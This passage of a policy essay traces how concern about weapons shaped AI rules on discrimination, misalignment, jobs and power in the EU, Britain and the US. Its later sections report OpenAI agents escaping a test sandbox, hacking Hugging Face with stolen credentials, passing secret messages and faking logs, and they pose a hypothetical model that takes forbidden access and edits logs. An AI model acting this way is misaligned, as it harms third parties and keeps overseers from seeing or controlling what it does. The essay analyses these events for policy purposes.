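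The legal argument also doesn't explain the timing. When the drafters chose the risks for the second draft, they had already considered whether each was "specific to high-impact capabilities", and they included discrimination. The Act did not change in the following months. Perhaps they came to apply the test more strictly. They had warned that anything in the second draft might change, and the Commission's AI Office had added a note that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for every company, whether or not it signed the code. The note could have made the drafters more cautious about including a risk that fitted the definition badly. But they may also have wanted a shorter list for other reasons.

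### Whether other laws fill the gap

The drafters said that other parts of the AI Act and European laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets were better suited to the risks they had removed. The argument is serious, as it was for Biden's order, because European law already forbids employers from discriminating by sex or race, whatever software they use.

CDT replied that most of these laws apply to the wrong companies. Suppose a small firm builds software for screening job applicants on top of a large company's model. The AI Act treats such software as high-risk, so the small firm has to manage the risks to applicants' rights. But it only has to address risks it can reasonably reduce through its product's design or by giving users adequate information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the firm may be unable to remove it, and the company that could remove it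 has no duty to do so under these provisions. The firm may not even know what to look for, because the third draft required developers to document how they had checked their training data for bias, but not to share this with the businesses that used their models.

The other laws have narrower gaps of their own:

- The EU's law on online platforms requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
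- The law on digital markets applies to a few very large "gatekeeper" companies and doesn't require any assessment of fundamental rights.
- Data protection law does cover personal data in AI models, but regulators decide case by case whether a particular model falls under it.

The high-risk category also has an exception for software that does simple or preparatory tasks, such as handling files. The EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), warned that such software can still harm people if its results are inaccurate, and that a broad reading of the exception could create loopholes. The drafters had left discrimination to the rest of the Act, including the high-risk rules. Those rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

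### What changed in the final code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the same four risks but gave the others more weight. Every signatory must now list further risks that might be systemic, drawing on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and, for the first time, concentration of power. The signatory then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

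Earlier drafts listed discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, and it stayed on the list. The drafters added another source, capabilities that could lead to "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". If a company concludes that discrimination is a systemic risk of its model, it has to test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable, just as it would for weapons. In its summary of the code, CSET also writes that companies are expected to look for risks beyond the four.

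"Optional" therefore describes the third draft better than the final code, which requires companies to look into risks such as discrimination but lets them decide whether those risks are systemic. The difference may be small in practice. According to Samwald and colleagues, an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A company could look into discrimination, decide that much older models discriminate too, and conclude that the risk isn't systemic. It can't rule out CBRN weapons this way, because the code already counts them as a systemic risk.

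Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that had raised concerns about privacy, bias and harmful content. According to DeepSeek, R1 took too little computing power to fall under the stricter rules automatically, but the AI Office could still have designated it as a model with systemic risk. They argued that under the third draft, DeepSeek could then have signed the code without having to deal with biased output. Under the final code, the company would at least have to consider the problem, and the AI Office could ask how it reached its conclusion.

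### Did weapons push discrimination off the European list?

The drafts give little evidence that discrimination and CBRN weapons competed for a place on the list. Two drafts listed both, and nothing limited the list to four entries. If the drafters had deleted CBRN weapons in March 2025, discrimination would still have failed their legal test. Two of the four surviving risks, loss of control and manipulation, aren't about weapons, and the entry on manipulation mentions threats to democratic processes and the exploitation of people based on characteristics such as race.

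The drafters were also a mixed group, so the final list is hard to explain as the work of people who cared only about pathogens. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups, is among the best-known scientists warning of catastrophic risks from AI. But Anka Reuel, a vice-chair, had co-written the sceptical review that called biological harm from AI a future risk rather than an immediate threat.

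Fear of weapons may have had an earlier and less direct effect, through the Act itself. Lawmakers agreed on the definition of systemic risk in late 2023, just after the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order, when officials were paying close attention to sudden new abilities in the largest models. A definition built around such abilities fits weapons much better than bias. But weapons were only one of the dangers that led governments to concentrate on frontier models, and the negotiators evidently believed their definition covered discrimination.

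Pressure from companies is the main rival explanation. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues say that the decision to downgrade so many risks to human rights showed a process "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". They report that a participant at a March 2025 workshop said requirements on AI companies needed to be reduced so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules prevented them from naming the speaker, so the remark is hard to weigh. The third draft contains somewhat firmer evidence of outside influence. Its drafters say that feedback from stakeholders led them to make measurable levels of danger optional for risks off the main list. But they received 336 responses to the second draft and don't say which ones persuaded them.

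Lobbying could also explain why the entry on weapons stayed in. The leading AI companies already tested their models for help with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks under their own safety policies, so these entries required little new work from them. Karnofsky found that such requirements are the easiest to pass. The earlier focus on weapons could therefore have protected the entry on weapons without contributing to the removal of the one on discrimination.

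The fit is imperfect, because many developers had also published tests for social bias, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from the main risks in its own policy in April 2025 while manipulation stayed in the code. Most likely, the drafters were under pressure to shorten the list and used a defensible legal test to decide what to cut.

### Britain's institute changes its name

When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised that the institute would examine everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias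 or freedom of speech.

Ministers defended the change by saying that the institute's work had never centred on bias and that other government programmes dealt with it. The institute's record supports the first claim. It had done some research on bias, but the first results it published from tests of leading models, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, AI agents and the strength of the models' safeguards.

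But this defence also helps the critics. If bias was a small part of the work from the start, the institute had neglected one of its founding promises long before it changed its name, and the new name made that neglect official. A new body that promises to study many harms and then spends most of its effort on a few is a plausible example of crowding out within an institution.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how data and AI affect society, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the work of its own AI institute. It said this risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed, including some the government had promised to tackle through that institute, and that it was unclear who would now tackle them.

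Britain also had other programmes, including a 2023 government offer of up to £400,000 for projects to reduce bias and discrimination in AI systems. The taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute had started with £100 million. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because regulators for equality and data protection also work on biased software and the institute has to pay for expensive technical staff. But none of the alternatives had access to unreleased models comparable to the institute's, so they couldn't easily take over testing the newest models for bias.

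Fear of weapons played a larger part here than in Brussels because the government defined the institute's purpose in terms of security. Officials who select AI risks by their threat to national security will readily include weapons but not an unfair hiring program. Theorists of securitization would predict roughly this, and the institute's new team on criminal misuse, set up with the Home Office, also fits the pattern. But the institute continued to work on misalignment, so its new remit was not limited to deliberate attacks.

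The government also seems to have had other motives. It presented the change as part of its plan for economic growth, and on the same day announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which called for inclusive AI. The promise that the institute would stay away from free speech is especially revealing, because concern about pathogens doesn't explain it. The government may have wanted good relations with the new administration in Washington, since American conservatives often described work on bias and misinformation as censorship. No published document shows that this was the reason, so it remains an inference from the timing and the wording.

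### Washington turns against bias work

In the United States the motive was much more open. Three days after taking office, President Trump signed an order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". "Bias" now meant mainly political slant, especially to the left, rather than unequal treatment of women or racial minorities. By March 2025, new instructions to outside researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and made reducing ideological bias a priority.

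An order in April, which applied well beyond AI, directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than another even if nobody intended it to. These rules matter a great deal for AI because a hiring program has no intentions, so a rejected applicant usually has to show that its results are unequal. The federal government had now largely stopped bringing such cases.

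In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Yet the new centre's main tasks still concerned security, including the danger of weapons. In July the AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guide to managing AI risk. An order issued the same day told agencies to avoid buying what its title called "woke AI".

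The administration would almost certainly have dropped fairness from its AI policy even without concern about AI and weapons. It also ended diversity programmes in the civil service, put pressure on universities to end theirs and changed the rules for federal contractors, and none of those decisions had anything to do with weapons. So although weapons stayed in the AI policy while fairness went, one probably did not crowd out the other.

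Fear of weapons probably helped the institute survive instead. The institute came from Biden's policy, had "safety" in its name, and stood for much that the new administration disliked. National security gave officials a reason to keep its staff and its agreements with AI companies. Without that reason, the institute would most likely have closed, which would not have restored any tests for discrimination.

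### Colorado's law

Colorado passed the most ambitious American law on AI discrimination in May 2024. It covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Both developers and the organisations using these systems would have to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Organisations using a system would also have to assess its effects and tell people when it had contributed to a decision against them.

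Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, published a statement of his reservations when he signed the law. He worried that its complicated requirements would discourage companies from developing AI in the state, and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. Technology companies and business groups lobbied hard for changes, while consumer groups and unions defended the main protections.

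Legislators failed to agree on amendments in the spring of 2025. They tried again in August, in a special session that Polis had called mainly because of a state budget shortfall, but still could not agree on the substance. They postponed the law to 30 June 2026 instead, and later revised it.

In December 2025 President Trump added to the pressure by signing an order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. He singled out Colorado's, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers. The order can't explain the original delay, which Colorado's Democratic majority had voted for four months earlier.

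Weapons had almost nothing to do with the delay of Colorado's law. The law didn't mention them, and no bill on frontier models competed with it for legislators' time or supporters. Arguments about compliance costs and the state's appeal to business were enough to delay it. Colorado is a useful comparison for the European code because it shows that rules on bias can lose ground without competition from catastrophic risk.

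California, by contrast, acted on both catastrophic risks and discrimination. In September 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a law on frontier models that covers catastrophic risks such as help with CBRN weapons. Two days later, new state rules on discrimination by automated hiring systems came into force. The legislature wrote SB 53, and the state's civil rights council wrote the hiring rules. This is consistent with the idea that the two harms compete for attention mainly when the same officials have to deal with them.

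### How far the other explanations go

Partisan opposition to diversity policy explains the American federal changes better than anything else. It explains why they reached well beyond AI and why "bias" took on a new meaning. It may also have influenced Britain indirectly. It explains much less about Brussels, where conservative and liberal negotiators protested against dropping discrimination as a concern, or about the first delay in Colorado.

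Lobbying and growth policy are harder to separate. A company that wants fewer rules usually says that rules hold back innovation, and a politician may agree without any pressure. Lobbying and growth policy both plainly played a part in Colorado. There is less public evidence of corporate pressure in Brussels, but the wish to attract AI companies was strong enough that the Commission soon proposed delaying other parts of the Act as well.

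These motives also help explain why bias was easier to drop as a priority than weapons. Rules on discrimination affect banks, landlords, hospitals and almost every large employer, so they have many opponents. Rules on CBRN weapons apply to a handful of AI companies, most of which already say they accept the need for tests. A government that wants to look friendly to business can drop the discrimination rules and keep the weapons rules at little political risk, even if it thinks the two harms are equally serious.

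The most respectable explanation is a division of labour in which equality law would handle discrimination, and in Europe it was partly correct. But governments that meant to move the problem to a better place would have had good reason to strengthen the laws and programmes that were supposed to take over. Instead, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, and the American government cut back enforcement of the rules that catch unintentional discrimination. The British government kept its equality law, but the Ada Lovelace Institute still couldn't tell who would test the most advanced models for bias.

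## Whether rules justified by weapons also reach misalignment

Misalignment mostly remained a concern in AI policy while discrimination became less prominent. Loss of control is one of the four risks in the EU's code of practice, and Britain's AI institute continued to study it after being renamed. These examples bear on the last claim in the defence of the weapons frame, that oversight justified by the risk of weapons also serves other purposes. Safety researchers such as Shlegeris doubt this claim because filters that stop terrorists do nothing about an AI system that works against its own developer.

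Laws in California, New York and Illinois all name both CBRN weapons and models that escape control. California's was already in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but state officials said OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

### What the three laws cover

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is built around the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

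- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Only the weapons clause is mainly about people misusing a model. A cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step would probably fall outside the definition, because a person is supervising the model. So although the list starts with weapons, most of it concerns models acting on their own, which would be surprising if weapons had pushed misalignment out of the law.

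Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Because that clause concerns use inside the company, it has little to do with terrorists outside it. Developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

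The law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, though. A company with a weak plan can comply if the plan covers the required topics and the company describes it honestly and follows it.

New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to revise it, and that the revisions of March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. The same firm, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the definition of catastrophic risk in Illinois's SB 315 "virtually identical" to the other two. The laws differ more in how they work:

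| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |

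The Illinois audits could matter a lot for misalignment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and gives them access to unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the company has done what the law requires, including managing the risk that a model gets around its overseers. But if the company followed a poor plan, the auditor can only report that it complied.

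None of the laws covers seizures of power, the other half of the safety researchers' complaint. If a chief executive used an obedient model to take over a government, the model would be under human control throughout, and the takeover might not involve CBRN weapons.

### What a company has to report

A developer's duty to report depends on a separate term, "critical safety incident". SB 53 lists four kinds:

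| What happens | Harm needed before the company must report |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from that risk |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the episode must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must not happen in a test designed to provoke such deception |

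A loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, and deception can be reportable when nobody is hurt. Some invented cases show how this works.

Suppose a man uses a frontier model to learn how to grow and spread a dangerous virus. The company's filters miss his questions, and the police arrest him before he releases anything. The company doesn't have to report this to the state, because there was no harm and the model didn't deceive anyone. If he releases the virus and 60 people die, the company must report it, provided the model gave expert-level help that wasn't publicly available in much the same form. If five people die, it is unclear whether the company must report it, because a lawyer could argue that the risk was catastrophic even though the harm was smaller.

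Suppose a model doing routine programming for its developer gives itself access to a system it was told to leave alone, then edits the logs so that its supervisors won't notice. This fits the clause on deception quite well, since the model is evading monitoring outside any test designed to see whether it would. But the company is the first to judge whether the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it could argue that hiding one login does little to show that the model might kill 50 people.

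The last case is an employer whose hiring software, built on a frontier model, rejects thousands of qualified women. SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to report this, even if the women lost more than $1 billion in wages, because unfair rejection isn't one of the model behaviors the law covers. The women would have to rely on civil-rights law, including California's rules on automated hiring.

So the law covers a misaligned model somewhat more readily than a foiled biological attack, and it does not cover discrimination at all. On paper, this is a good result for people who worry about misalignment.

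### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't count

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could test how good they were at hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the test environment's only route to the internet was an internal service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one that was online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in using stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

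A later investigation by the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, which Shlegeris runs, made the episode look worse. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

At a hearing in the state assembly on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The models had carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, two of the behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk. But most of the triggers were not met, because nobody died or was injured and nobody has suggested that the damage came near $1 billion.

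It is harder to say whether the clause on deception applies. KQED says that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer, and this one was designed to measure hacking. Faking logs looks much like a deceptive technique for avoiding monitoring. The clause also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and there is a fair argument that the episode showed one, since hundreds of agents took part in an attack that nobody had ordered.

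Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, so officials may not have known about the logs. But a spokesperson for the same office later defended the narrow reading, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The public would also have learned little from a report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the state only has to publish anonymised, aggregated information about them once a year, starting in 2027. Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside investigators OpenAI chose to let in. Those investigators could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked.

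The threshold for computing power leaves another gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that SB 53 would miss DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

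### Did the focus on weapons make the law too narrow?

A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion makes sense for a weapon, because an attack does its damage all at once, but it is a poor way to find out about misalignment. A government would want to hear about a model that escapes from a test and harms nobody, since the next model may be more capable. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for the same reason. The weapons frame may therefore seem to be to blame for a law that applies only after harm on that scale.

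However, SB 1047, the vetoed bill whose definition of critical harm began with CBRN weapons, handled near misses better. It would have required companies to report incidents that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if that harm never occurred. Its list of such incidents included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a similar clause, but the state dropped it when it adopted California's definitions.

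Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill's wording supports him. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack increased the risk of critical harm, but the absence of injuries wouldn't have exempted it.

The narrowing seems to have come from opposition to regulation. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after objections from companies and from eight California members of Congress, who called the concerns behind it hypothetical. KQED reports that Wiener softened the next bill to overcome industry resistance. In New York, Hochul complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The focus on weapons didn't force legislators to leave out near misses, since a bill could start with weapons and still cover them.

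The opponents of SB 1047 also dismissed a danger that has since partly materialized, though the attack was far less severe than the disasters the bill described. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode AI, argues that the bill would have started work on compulsory audits and given companies a duty to prevent incidents like this one. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have moved state policy forward by "about two years". Neither can know whether an auditor would have noticed the flaw in OpenAI's package service.

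### Alignment work at Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is stronger evidence that a body with a security remit can work on misalignment. In April 2025, two months after it was renamed, it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission, such as buying computing power and getting past identity checks. The institute later reported that the best models' success rate on tests of this kind had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests cover simplified parts of the task, and a high score doesn't show that a model would try to copy itself.

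In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping advanced AI systems safe and under control. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud-computing business and Anthropic. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million with help from new contributors, including OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to about 60 projects in eight countries.

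The fund is large for a small field. The institute's whole budget is roughly £66 million a year, although this comparison overstates the fund's relative size because the fund lasts more than a year and includes money from companies. The fund is also far larger than the government's earlier offer for projects on bias, so misalignment fared much better than discrimination under the same security heading.

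It is less clear that concern about weapons led to the interest in misalignment. The institute promised to study loss of control when it opened in 2023, and one of the Bletchley roundtables covered it. Fear of extinction, which leading AI scientists had expressed publicly that spring, explains the interest at least as well. The security remit did keep the work going after ministers changed the institute's name and priorities. An official can easily describe an AI system that evades control as a security threat.

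### Misalignment in company frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks have generally been less firm on misalignment than on weapons. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets danger levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and requires safeguards when a model reaches one. It lists a model's ability to copy itself, hide its abilities during tests or undermine safeguards as "research categories", which carry weaker commitments. Meta's February 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

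Google DeepMind went further in September 2025, when it extended its rules to cover the danger that a model might interfere with people's ability to direct, change or shut it down. That autumn Anthropic published an assessment of whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage the company's work, and judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. That assessment is closer to Shlegeris and Stein-Perlman's concerns than another test of whether a novice can grow a virus would be.

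According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's latest index of company safety found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

The state laws may have helped here. Karnofsky found that governments mostly require what companies already do, but SB 53 required more than some companies were doing. A company whose framework dealt only with hackers and terrorists now has to explain how it would handle a model that gets around its overseers. It could do this in a page of generalities, but the Illinois audits should at least make it harder to publish a plan and then ignore it.

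The Hugging Face attack suggests a subtler gap that a focus on misuse can leave. OpenAI was measuring a dangerous skill, much as companies measure a model's ability to help with weapons. In tests like this, the company removes the filters to find out what a determined criminal could get from the model. That makes sense if the criminal is the danger, but it is much riskier if the model itself might use the skill, because the company has then removed some of its protections against the attacker. OpenAI had considered misalignment, since it put the models in an isolated environment, but the isolation wasn't strong enough to hold a model that was trying to get out.

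### Loss of control becomes a political issue

The Hugging Face attack was one of several incidents. In April 2026, according to KQED, a researcher had asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from a sealed test system and send a message. It did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic later said that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) also lists incidents at Google and Meta. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

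By September more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for AI development to slow down, Mission Local reports, and an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the risks. Wiener and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, joined other legislators in calling for a slowdown.

OpenAI changed its position too. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

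California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation without waiting for a stronger law, and by early October his office had served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing, citing what OpenAI officials told Bonta's office. The complaint also accuses the company of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, misleading the public and obstructing the investigation. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had found.

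The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, neither of which specifically concerns weapons or AI. Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and an order to stop the practices. The US Federal Trade Commission, which is also investigating OpenAI and other developers, is a consumer-protection agency.

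The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with AI companies that Duball describes as a self-regulatory framework. In early December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Auditors could look for misaligned models as well as weak protections against bioweapons, but it is hard to say how much of either they will do until the standards are published.

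Britain moved loss of control to the top of its AI agenda. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Any British AI law would come later.

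The European Commission had the most direct legal route. Its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, after OpenAI's disclosure and before the autumn's investigations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early December it was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

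The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute its reach. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk properly. Unlike California's officials, the Commission can ask questions before there is an injury or a billion dollars of damage.

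### Would the incidents have forced the issue anyway?

Misalignment could probably have drawn attention without the focus on weapons. When one company's AI systems broke into another company's computers and the victim announced it, legislators didn't need years of testimony about bioweapons to see why that was alarming. Many people in Engagious's focus groups were alarmed too. Hacking also has its own police, laws and government agencies. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, people would have called it cyber-espionage.

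Besides attention, a government's response requires legal powers, some idea of what to ask and people who understand the problem. The institutions that grew up around frontier AI helped somewhat with these. Britain already had researchers testing whether models could copy themselves, and the Commission could turn to a code that named loss of control. Concern about weapons and fear of extinction both contributed to this work in both places, and nobody can say with much confidence how much each mattered.

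The American evidence is less favourable to the weapons frame. SB 53, the state law that named CBRN weapons, didn't produce a report, and the lawsuit relied on older laws. SB 53 did help modestly, because legislators could call a state official to a hearing and ask why it hadn't applied, and OpenAI could ask for amendments to it. Starting without a law would have taken longer. But any law on frontier models would have helped in this way, whatever argument had got it passed.

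Newsom's office says that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats", and the law requires California's technology department to recommend updates every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. That review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, so legislators will have to change the definition of an incident themselves to make another attack like the Hugging Face one clearly reportable.

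## Why jobs and concentration of power received so little law

From 2025, members of Congress took more interest in AI's effect on jobs, but their proposals led to hardly any law. Concentration of power received even less attention, and Hung and colleagues found only one federal document with detailed measures against it. The focus on weapons does little to explain the lack of law on jobs, though it may explain somewhat more of the lack of law on concentration of power. Some critics go further and argue that treating AI as a security matter has itself concentrated power in the White House and a few large companies.

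### Counting the lost jobs

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make major companies and federal agencies report regularly on how AI was changing their workforces. The reports would cover new hires as well as layoffs, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025), and the Labor Department would publish the results. The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, according to its official record, U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025).

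GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six federal bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026, including this one. They mainly aim to collect better data and support worker training. Both might help, but neither would require employers to keep workers or share their savings from AI. None of the six seems to have passed. In August 2026, a selective list of federal AI bills from the law firm Steptoe (2026) included one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images.

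GovAI also doubts that the government could collect the data reliably. Suppose a company with 1,000 customer-service staff starts using an AI system and stops replacing people who leave. Two years later it employs 800 without having laid anyone off, and its managers may not know how many of the 200 jobs went because of AI and how many because business was slow. Training pilot schemes and grants, meanwhile, may grow too slowly if AI displaces workers faster than earlier technologies did.

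The evidence on employment was mixed when Hawley and Warner acted. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to show a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In October the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. Both findings could be right, because young workers in those occupations are a small part of the workforce. Legislators who had read both would have had good reason to ask for more data before doing anything expensive.

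The focus on weapons was strong throughout this period. California passed SB 53 two months before the Hawley-Warner bill, and the heads of the main AI companies wrote to Congress about synthetic DNA the following June. So legislators took an interest in jobs while the focus on weapons was still strong. But GovAI has no count for earlier years, so the six bills don't show how quickly that interest grew, or whether it would have grown faster if Congress had heard less about pathogens.

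### Why jobs bills stall without any help from weapons

As early as January 2018, Representative Darren Soto introduced the AI JOBS Act, which would have required the Labor Department to report on AI's effects on the workforce. It didn't become law. Nobody was worrying in 2018 that chatbots would help people make anthrax, so Congress evidently neglected the subject for other reasons.

A better explanation is that any serious measure would take money from somebody. If a company replaces 200 workers with AI, its owners gain from the same decision that costs the workers their wages. Legislators who want to help the workers have to choose among measures such as higher unemployment benefits, a tax on automation and limits on layoffs, each of which has organised opponents. Republican local officials were also less willing than Democratic ones to support even retraining. A reporting requirement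 avoids most of these arguments, which is probably why a Republican and a Democrat could agree on one. Everyone in Congress opposes bioweapons, although members disagree about what AI companies should do to prevent them.

Competition with China is another obstacle. When the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan in 2025, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, predicted that officials would answer every question about jobs with "But what about China?" The administration did present AI as central to American competitiveness, and it was hostile to regulation generally. The White House's June order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with praise for slashing the constraints that Biden had placed on developers. The argument about competition with China also concerns national security, but it would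 count against rules on layoffs even if AI posed no CBRN risk.

The most important difference may be the powers presidents already have. Biden could demand reports on frontier models under the Defense Production Act, and Trump could restrict those models under export law. No comparable statute lets a president tell employers how many people to keep. The Labor Department is responsible for workers, but it would need Congress to give it strong new powers. A government can therefore do more about weapons than about jobs, even when it cares about both equally.

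### Two fears about concentrated power

Scholars of AI ethics who worry about concentrated power are usually worried about companies. A few firms own most of the computing power, the data and the best models, and they can use their money to influence the rules. A coalition that included the AI Now Institute, Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and a teachers' union warned in a joint statement against letting the industry "write the rules for AI and our economy". Most of what the coalition fears is legal, including companies growing rich, replacing their workers and lobbying against taxes.

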